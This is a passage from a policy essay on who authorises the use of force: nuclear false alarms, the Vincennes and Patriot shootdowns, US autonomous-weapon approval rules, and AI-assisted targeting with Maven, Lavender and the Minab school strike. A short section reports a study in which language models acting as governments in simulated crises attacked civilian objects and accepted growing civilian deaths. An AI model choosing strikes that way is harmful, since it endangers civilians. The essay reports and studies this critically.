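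The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked whether American precautions might set off Soviet warnings, which might then set off American warnings, a US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Hart and Goldwater recommended that the officers who decide whether the country is under attack should stay separate from those who would respond to it. They admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally. Still, the reasoning is sensible, because a commander whose bombers may be destroyed on the runway has a strong reason to believe an alarm.

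### Petrov's judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when new satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov's job was to evaluate the data and report to his superiors, and he reported a false alarm (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

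Petrov doubted the warning because five missiles made little sense as an opening attack, he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack immediately, because they would not have detected real missiles until minutes later. Few duty officers could have known the system as well as Petrov did. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs, and notes that it had entered service in 1982 before it was fully ready.

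Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors would have made the decision. The popular claim that he saved the world assumes that they would have fired on a satellite warning alone, but Soviet planners had built their forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Petrov also may not have been the only channel for the warning. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a weak source, says the computer alerted the general staff automatically once it counted five missiles. If so, Petrov's report mattered because it contradicted a warning the computer had already sent.

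Soviet engineers later built Perimeter to deal with the opposite danger, that an attack would kill the leaders before they could respond. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and no contact with political or military leaders, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the missiles. In terms of an escalation protocol, Perimeter made retaliation available as the default action when no leader replied.

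### Two people and a code

US nuclear forces adopted the two-person rule early in the Cold War so that nobody could be alone with a weapon or launch one alone. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers each check that an order is genuine, then turn their keys together in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule does not protect against two people who conspire.

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe, where allied aircraft carried some of the bombs and few Americans stood guard. A thief, an allied crew or a pair of disloyal officers could hold a locked weapon and still be unable to use it, as long as commanders higher up kept the code to themselves.

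Neither device tests whether an order is wise. In the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the crews verify only that the order is authentic. A president who believed a false alarm could issue a valid order that would pass both devices, and only the warning ladder guards against that.

### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement does not define control or include a means of verification, and neither country could enforce it.

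The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, is law, but its section on AI and nuclear weapons is a statement of policy. It says that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. The section sets no penalty and gives no court or inspector a role, and Congress can repeal it. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

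These commitments concern the decision and its execution more than the information that leads to it. In June 1980, people controlled every nuclear decision, and the trouble was entirely in the information on their screens. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. That promise was executive policy, which a later administration can replace.

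*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that the opacity of AI systems makes warning information harder to check. In 1980 the raw sensor readings were on the same board as the computer's output, so a duty officer could compare them at a glance. If a model combines all the sensor readings into one assessment, the officer can't make that comparison unless designers deliberately preserve it.

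### Air defence and the USS Vincennes

An incoming missile may leave no time for even one conference, so commanders delegate some of their authority in advance. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, links radar, computers and missiles. In its semi-automatic mode, it tracks targets and prepares an engagement, but a person must fire. In its most automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets criteria the captain approved beforehand, unless someone intervenes. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, offers a similar choice. Its operator either approves each engagement or monitors the system as it engages and can stop it.

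On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The captain made the decision to fire after members of his crew told him that the aircraft was a descending F-14 fighter. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the Aegis system had worked as designed. Its recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code.

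Part of the error came from how the equipment presented information. To read an aircraft's identification signal, an operator placed a marker over it on the screen, and the marker did not follow the aircraft. The operator probably left it over the airport at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft also used, and picked up a signal from one of them. The large screens did not show altitude, so operators had to read it as a changing number on a small display and work out whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

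Fogarty attributed the false reports of a descent to stress and to what he called scenario fulfilment, meaning that the crew expected an attack and fitted the data to it. The captain had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. His authority was clear, and he told his superior what he intended to do, but his superior knew only what the ship had reported. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

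### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado case found that Patriot had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed as well. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace and operated largely on their own. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the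 crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

The F/A-18 incident looks more like a failure of authority. The Patriot system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

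The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and criticised the decision to operate it largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq the coalition faced few enemy missiles and made about 41,000 flights, which some 60 Patriot units could observe millions of times in all. With that many observations, an error rate of one in a million is enough to kill friendly crews. The board also blamed poor identification equipment and the lack of a shared air picture, and recommended more control by operators.

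### Did a person save the day, or cause the disaster?

The false alarms of 1979–1983 are weak evidence that people are good at judging nuclear warnings. No real attack took place, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have had a perfect record. The alarms show that trained people can reject a false warning, but not whether they would have accepted a true one. In June 1980, Brown warned Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead anyone to ignore a real one. By then, many officers were already taking the June alarm less seriously than November's, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

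The American officers also had advantages that the Patriot crew did not. They could look at sensor data that had not passed through the faulty computer, they had several minutes to decide, and their first precautions, such as starting engines, were easy to reverse. The Patriot crew had one source of information, and firing on the Tornado could not be undone. A more careful crew might have helped, but a working link to the wider air picture would have given even an average crew a reason to hesitate.

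The correct altitude was available on the Vincennes throughout, but good data were not enough. Blaming the captain alone ignores the display and the reports on which he acted. Concluding that Aegis should have decided by itself would be just as hasty. The system had measured the aircraft's flight correctly but had not identified it as an airliner, and its response in automatic mode would have depended on criteria that the same captain would have approved.

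## Who must approve a weapon with autonomous functions before it is used?

The Patriot battery that shot down the F/A-18 fired on its own because the US Army had fielded a weapon with an automatic mode. Approving a weapon is a separate decision from ordering an attack with it, and officials usually have months or years to make it. In the United States they follow Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

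### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the software is. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This category includes operator-supervised systems, which let an operator watch and stop an engagement and correspond to a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

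If an operator orders a drone to destroy the four tanks in a particular column, the drone is semi-autonomous because the operator has selected a specific target group, even if the drone steers itself and times its own attack. If the order is to destroy any tank of a certain model in a valley, the drone is autonomous, because a model of tank is a general class. A drone that can do both needs the same approval as an autonomous one.

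A weapon system whose software finds and ranks possible targets remains semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which ones to engage. The directive does not cover software that is not part of a weapon system, cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed vehicles.

### Human judgement without a human in the loop

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not require a human in the loop for every attack, although many people believe it does. The policy neither bans lethal autonomous weapons nor requires a person to control them manually. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, most of which concerns how to approve weapons that choose their own targets. Requiring a person to approve each target would contradict that purpose.

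The weapon's design must allow the people who command and operate it to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. The judgement concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. For example, a commander could decide that a missile may attack air defence radars in a certain area for the next two hours, and the missile would then choose which radars to attack.

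The flexibility has a practical justification. A ship's crew under attack from twenty missiles cannot wait for twenty approvals, and a weapon that attacks radars in an empty desert needs less supervision than one used in a city. However, "appropriate" cannot be measured, so two officials could read the same test results and disagree about whether the standard is met, and neither could show that the other was wrong. The protection therefore depends heavily on who decides and what evidence they must see.

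### What the tests must show

Designers must verify the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or escalate to an operator for further input before continuing.

The testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms. Any change made after the first operational tests requires new tests to ensure that it has not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings too, because software that worked in one place may fail in another.

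The directive contains no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as never firing. A single limit would make little sense for weapons as different as a torpedo and a device that disables small drones, but someone still has to set a limit for each weapon before the tests begin. The tests would be a weak check if the service could choose its threshold after seeing the results. Under the directive, the Pentagon's research chief oversees minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

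### Three signatures, twice

Unless an autonomous weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it before fielding, which means operational use rather than tests, exercises or experiments.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
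| Human judgement | The design allows it | Demonstrations of the equipment, training and doctrine have shown that it works |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct the weapon quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

At the first point, the officials must also verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. A working group of lawyers, testers, policy staff and military planners supports the officials.

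Three approvals offer more protection when they come from different offices, because the policy chief, the engineer and the senior officer have different training and different reasons to object. But all three work for the Secretary of Defense, so the senior review is a strong form of supervision that the Secretary can overrule.

A weapon needs a new review at both points if a service changes its algorithms, mission, intended targets or environment so substantially that it falls outside what the officials approved. An engineer's update could do this without changing how the weapon looks, so somebody has to compare each new version with the approved one.

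### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against urgent or massed attacks, as long as the targets are materiel (equipment rather than people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed craft against materiel targets;
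- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, such as jammers.

(The Congressional Research Service describes senior review as covering some semi-autonomous weapons, but the directive exempts them.)

A new air defence system like Patriot or Aegis, used in automatic mode to protect a base or ship from missiles, would probably qualify for the second exemption. The speed of such attacks justifies the exemption, but the Patriot incidents of 2003 involved this kind of system, and a restriction to "materiel" does little to protect the crew of an aircraft that the system mistakes for a missile. Exempt weapons still have to pass the tests and a legal review, so those two steps matter more for them.

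The service that wants the weapon usually makes the first judgement about whether it is exempt from senior review. It must document that judgement and can ask the working group for advice. This is a weak trigger for escalation, since the people who would have to wait for the review help decide whether it is necessary. Commanders in the field need the senior officials' specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption.

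The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, at the request of any of the four reviewing officials. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver lifts the signature requirement and the review criteria, but the separate requirements for human judgement, testing and legal review remain.

### How often have officials used the review?

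The Pentagon has not published a count of the weapons its officials approved, refused or exempted. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service gave no count either, and noted that senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

Three laws require that Congress be kept informed, but none gives it a vote on any weapon. The first, for fiscal year 2024, requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons. The second, for 2025, requires a yearly report until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The third, for 2026, requires notice of any waiver.

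Outsiders cannot tell whether the review is demanding without a count of requests, refusals and waivers. If officials had refused no weapon in ten years, the military services might be submitting only good proposals or classifying most weapons as exempt, or the officials might be approving whatever they receive. Publishing the totals would help to distinguish these explanations without revealing what any weapon can do.

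### The legal review

Most countries have a treaty obligation to review new weapons, autonomous or not. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

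A government lawyer reviewing a weapon first checks whether a treaty bans it outright, as is the case for blinding lasers. The lawyer then considers whether it would cause unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target. The review assesses the weapon in its expected use and does not authorise any particular attack, so a soldier can still commit a war crime with a rifle that passed.

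Autonomy makes the question about aiming much harder because software has to do part of the work of distinguishing a fighter from a farmer, which a soldier with a rifle does alone. The lawyer needs to know how often the software confuses a bus with an armoured vehicle, and in what terrain and weather, so the legal answer depends on the engineers' test results. A software update can make both the test results and the legal answer out of date, which is why Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review for modifications as well as for new purchases.

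Although the rules come from outside the military, the review is internal. Protocol I creates no body to inspect reviews and does not require states to publish them. A lawyer who advises against a weapon may be very influential within a ministry, but outsiders normally cannot find out whether anyone followed the advice.

### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security. It gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required a review every year after that. According to the White House, the update should ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the same subject and its associated guidance, which included a list of prohibited uses of AI.

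The press reported at the end of September that no update had appeared, and no replacement text had become public by early December, so the 2023 directive remains the latest known version of the rule. An unpublished revision is possible because the law requires notice to the defence committees but not to the public.

Supporters of NSPM-11 stress speed and clear responsibility. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents it as a way to give forces the most advanced AI while ensuring responsible use. OODA Loop's *The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge* argues that critics overlook its main aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI. This argument has some merit, because a military that takes years to approve a useful defence also puts lives at risk.

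The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, takes the opposite view. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does require testing, forbid unlawful surveillance and hold commanders accountable at every level. But Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this accountability lies within the military chain of command, not with external regulators. The memorandum's final section also states that it creates no right enforceable in court, so someone harmed by a breach would need to rely on another law.

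Analysts also disagree about what the new directive should cover. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, proposes a broader definition, under which the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike would be a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap in the 2023 text, under which software that proposes hundreds of targets a day needs no senior review if an operator selects each one, even if the operator has only seconds to do so. It would also bring many more systems before the same few officials, who would need more staff or a way to sort serious cases from routine ones.

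### When a refusal needs a signature

Most of the rules above slow down approval. On 28 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum meant to speed up approval of systems that detect or stop hostile drones. Unidentified drones had been flying over American bases, and officials blamed slow approvals for the lack of defences. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that officials must now treat delay as an operational risk.

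The memorandum sets out an unusually complete escalation protocol. According to ExecutiveGov, every approval hurdle needs a responsible owner, a deadline and an escalation route. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body for counter-drone work. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. Silence does not count as consent, which is sensible because the equipment could bring down the wrong aircraft.

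The memorandum also shortens the reviews. Lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk, and officials must use clearances that other services or agencies have already given. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim approvals while others complete the paperwork. According to the Pentagon's press release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the rules on operational use have not changed and the memorandum does not authorise any breach of the law or of public safety.

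On 5 November Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance. Officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The correction also removed a line about that deputy helping to coordinate a fielding review.

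Requiring officials to give a signed reason for a refusal is a good idea, because a base commander who hears nothing for months can neither fix the problem nor appeal. But the published summaries do not mention a matching duty to explain an approval. For example, a safety officer may be unsure whether a jammer will interfere with a nearby airport. Only a refusal requires the officer to write a defence and report to a task force whose mission is to get the equipment into use, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the officer has a personal reason to approve.

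Sharing clearances has a similar drawback. It usually saves pointless work, but if the first service's reviewers missed a fault, every service that relies on their review will miss it too, whereas a fresh team might have found it. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by having a second team repeat a small random sample of reviews.

Counter-drone weapons are often exempt from the senior review. A jammer used against drones normally falls under the exemption for non-lethal force, and a gun that defends a base against a swarm while an operator watches falls under the exemption for local defence. The main checks on such systems before use are therefore the safety and legal reviews, which the memorandum compresses.

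### A new line of authority for drones

Hegseth had already changed who decides on uncrewed weapons. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), a memorandum of 29 June, created a single manager for most smaller drones, uncrewed vessels and ground vehicles, their software, and the systems that counter them. The manager directs their purchase, sets safety certification standards, decides when they are ready for mass production and can halt fielding. The manager can also direct other organisations' staff, but this authority does not cover the use of forces in operations.

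The memorandum leaves the senior review in place but changes the position of the officials who conduct it. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who must sign before fielding, now has to support the manager in buying the same weapons. Three of the four reviewing officials sit on the board that advises the manager. The fourth, the Under Secretary for Policy, keeps the lead on policy but has to coordinate any policy on uncrewed systems with the manager. The manager, who perhaps has the strongest reason to want the review waived, reports directly to the Deputy Secretary, who can waive it.

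On 30 September Hegseth announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The US military has 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a type of task. The most recent, Space Command, was created in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners intend to send the president a choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The two officials leading the project report directly to Hegseth.

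Accounts differ on whether Congress must approve a new combatant command. Vincent says that creating one requires a statute. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as the example of Space Command suggests. The Review is probably right about creating the command, but the Senate would still have to confirm its commander, and the special powers Hegseth wants over budgets and purchases may need legislation. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command in the annual defence bill, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support is uncertain. The project's leaders have written that the Secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

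At present the services organise, train and equip forces, and combatant commanders use them. The new command would take on part of the services' role for autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which the project's leaders promised that each regional commander could choose a different mix of systems and that nobody would declare a weapon ready "on paper". This would give the people who know what they need more influence over which weapons they get. It would also put the requirements, the purchases and much of the testing under people whose success depends on fielding autonomous weapons quickly. The Senate proposal includes authority over operational tests. An independent senior review would then be more valuable than it is now, but more officials would have reasons to see it as an obstacle.

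### The British alternative

Britain bases approval on the risk of the AI system rather than the category of the weapon. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, is a binding internal policy that covers AI throughout defence, from software that plans maintenance to software in weapons.

Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for ensuring that its projects follow the ministry's ethical principles for AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks of their systems and reassess them as the systems change. Riskier projects need more senior approval. The organisation that owns a routine project can approve it, while the riskiest projects go to the centre of the ministry and can reach ministers.

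British policy on these weapons resembles the American standard. In 2022 the ministry said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. It also said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American "appropriate". The legal position is firmer, because Britain ratified Protocol I in 1998 and is bound by Article 36. Military lawyers at the ministry's doctrine centre conduct the reviews.

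The United States and Britain would treat target-finding software differently. In the United States, the software avoids the senior review if an operator selects the target. In Britain, it could be rated high risk because of the consequences of an error, regardless of who formally selects the target. Britain also names an officer who remains responsible after the project begins, whereas the American officials sign at two fixed points and leave later monitoring to others.

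A risk rating is easier to distort than a category, though. An American service has to argue that a weapon falls within a written definition, while a British project team has to estimate how likely and serious a harm might be, often before anyone has used the system. If the team underestimates the risk, the decision stays at a lower level, where fewer people with no stake in the project will question the estimate.

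## Who authorises a strike when AI proposes the target?

Even after a weapon has passed every review, no one may fire it at a particular place without an order. In the US armed forces, that order results from the joint targeting cycle, the procedure for choosing targets, checking them and matching them with weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff have revised the procedure at least twice since its latest public edition, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

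Much of the work is now done through Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Today's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders and their staff, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times.

### One strike, step by step

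Suppose an enemy navy stores missiles in a warehouse on the edge of a port town, and planners want to destroy the building. An intelligence team nominates it as a target. The file gives the building's coordinates, what it is used for, and why destroying it would serve the commander's objectives.

Staff use Maven at this first step. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is used with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report that Maven generated and ranked targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Staff used to need hours to list proposed targets and assess how each fitted the aims of the operation, but before the attack on Iran they did much of this in several minutes.

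Analysts then vet the intelligence behind the file, checking whether the building really holds missiles, whether the coordinates are right and whether anything has changed since the last pictures. A 2016 Pentagon manual, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, warned in bold type that carelessness at this stage could have strategic consequences. Software can compare a file with new images much faster than an analyst, but only if someone has connected the software to the right records.

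Next, a military lawyer advises on whether the warehouse is a lawful target. It must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage. Staff check it against the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Other specialists estimate how many civilians the attack might kill, and may suggest a smaller bomb or a different hour to reduce that number.

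The file then goes to the officer with engagement authority for this kind of target. The officer can approve the strike, refuse it or refer the decision to a more senior officer. In a large campaign, a commander often approves a ranked list of targets, so one approval may cover hundreds of buildings.

The crew that fires the missile may be hundreds of kilometres away and know little about the target beyond its coordinates. Afterwards, analysts use new images and other reports to assess what the missile hit, whether the warehouse needs a second strike and whether civilians died.

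Officials told Bloomberg that Maven sits between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. The lawyer and the commander may therefore see the same information, assembled by Maven, as the planners, in which case an error in it will look the same to all of them. By contrast, the nuclear warning officers of 1980 could check a warning against separate sensor data.

### Who may accept civilian deaths?

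Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when, where and against whom units may use force. They also reserve some decisions for senior officers. Whether a strike needs a senior officer's approval depends partly on how many civilians planners expect it to kill, a figure they get from collateral damage estimation.

The Joint Chiefs' 2012 instruction on the method centres on five questions. Can planners positively identify the target? Are civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects? Would another weapon or method reduce the harm? If not, how many civilians will the strike probably kill or injure? And is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, or must a higher commander decide?

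Planners work through up to five levels of analysis and stop early if a simpler one shows the risk is low. They estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth level, from the type and size of the nearby buildings and how many people are usually inside by day or night. The method does not account for a missile that malfunctions or a family that happens to drive past.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all of them had been approved, though having to ask Rumsfeld may have discouraged weak proposals.

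In May 2013, President Obama set a much stricter rule for strikes outside areas of active hostilities, requiring near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured. The rules for the air war against Islamic State became looser. In April 2016, USA Today reported that since the previous autumn the Pentagon had let the general running the campaign approve strikes that put civilians at risk. Central Command had previously made those decisions. In several areas, strikes could go ahead with up to ten expected civilian deaths. Officials wanted faster decisions because targets were escaping while commanders waited for permission.

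More recently, the Trump administration lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened target categories, according to current and former national security staff interviewed for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

These thresholds determine only who must approve a strike. The law separately prohibits any attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, so killing three civilians to destroy an empty truck could be illegal even if a junior officer had the authority to approve three deaths.

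The larger weakness is that the estimate depends on the answer to the first of the five questions. If a file wrongly describes a school as a barracks, planners will count the people inside as soldiers. The expected number of civilian deaths will be low, so the case will not go to a senior officer. Azmat Khan's 2021 New York Times investigation of the Pentagon's casualty records found that misidentification played a part in 17% of the incidents but caused nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

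A language model's tolerance for casualties can also shift without anyone changing a rule. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had three models act as governments in 90 simulated crises and scored each strike they chose by its expected civilian deaths. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Every model attacked civilian objects, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 only 0.90. The models were off-the-shelf versions that are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use or told them to obey a commander's threshold. Even so, the gap between them supports Drinkall's argument that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. It is also a reason to keep casualty limits outside the model, as Wei and Shu propose for escalation thresholds.

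### What did approval achieve in Gaza?

The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 men.

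According to these officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system was wrong about 10% of the time. About two weeks into the war, commanders allowed staff to adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The officers also said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

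Israel's military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who they are. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces could attack. Under its rules, analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definition and the military's own restrictions. The military also said it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

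By the officers' account, approval achieved very little, because the person formally responsible for each decision had not learned enough to make it. At 20 seconds each, one analyst could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking for a man's voice would remove women listed by mistake, but not a policeman, or a civilian who had been given a militant's old phone. If the 10% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

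According to the military, the approval was the actual decision. The database indicated where to look, and an analyst then had to build a case from other evidence. This would be a real safeguard if analysts had the time and freedom to reject names.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. Anonymous witnesses may be wrong or untypical, but a written rule is not evidence that tired staff followed it. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would do much to settle the dispute, but Israel has not published them.

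The evidence on permitted casualties is stronger. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the Hamas attack but insisted they remained lawful. Commanders, not software, set that limit, and by raising it they reduced the number of strikes that needed a more senior officer's approval, however carefully analysts had identified the targets.

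### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

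The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most of what is known comes from anonymous officials. Central Command carried out the strike. An investigative team from outside the command gave it the findings in April, an official told Egypt Independent. The official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

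Officials involved in the inquiry agree that the basic error was in the main targeting database, which still listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The land had once belonged to a base of the Guard's navy. A wall had separated the school from the base since 2015, and the school had its own entrances by early 2016, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from satellite images. The school may still have had links to the Guard's navy, but that alone would not make it a military target.

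Targeting staff used seven-year-old images that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. That is puzzling, because a commercial image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An analyst noticed the changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

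The officials described three other failures. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's civilian protection teams by roughly 90%, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether one would have caught the mistake.

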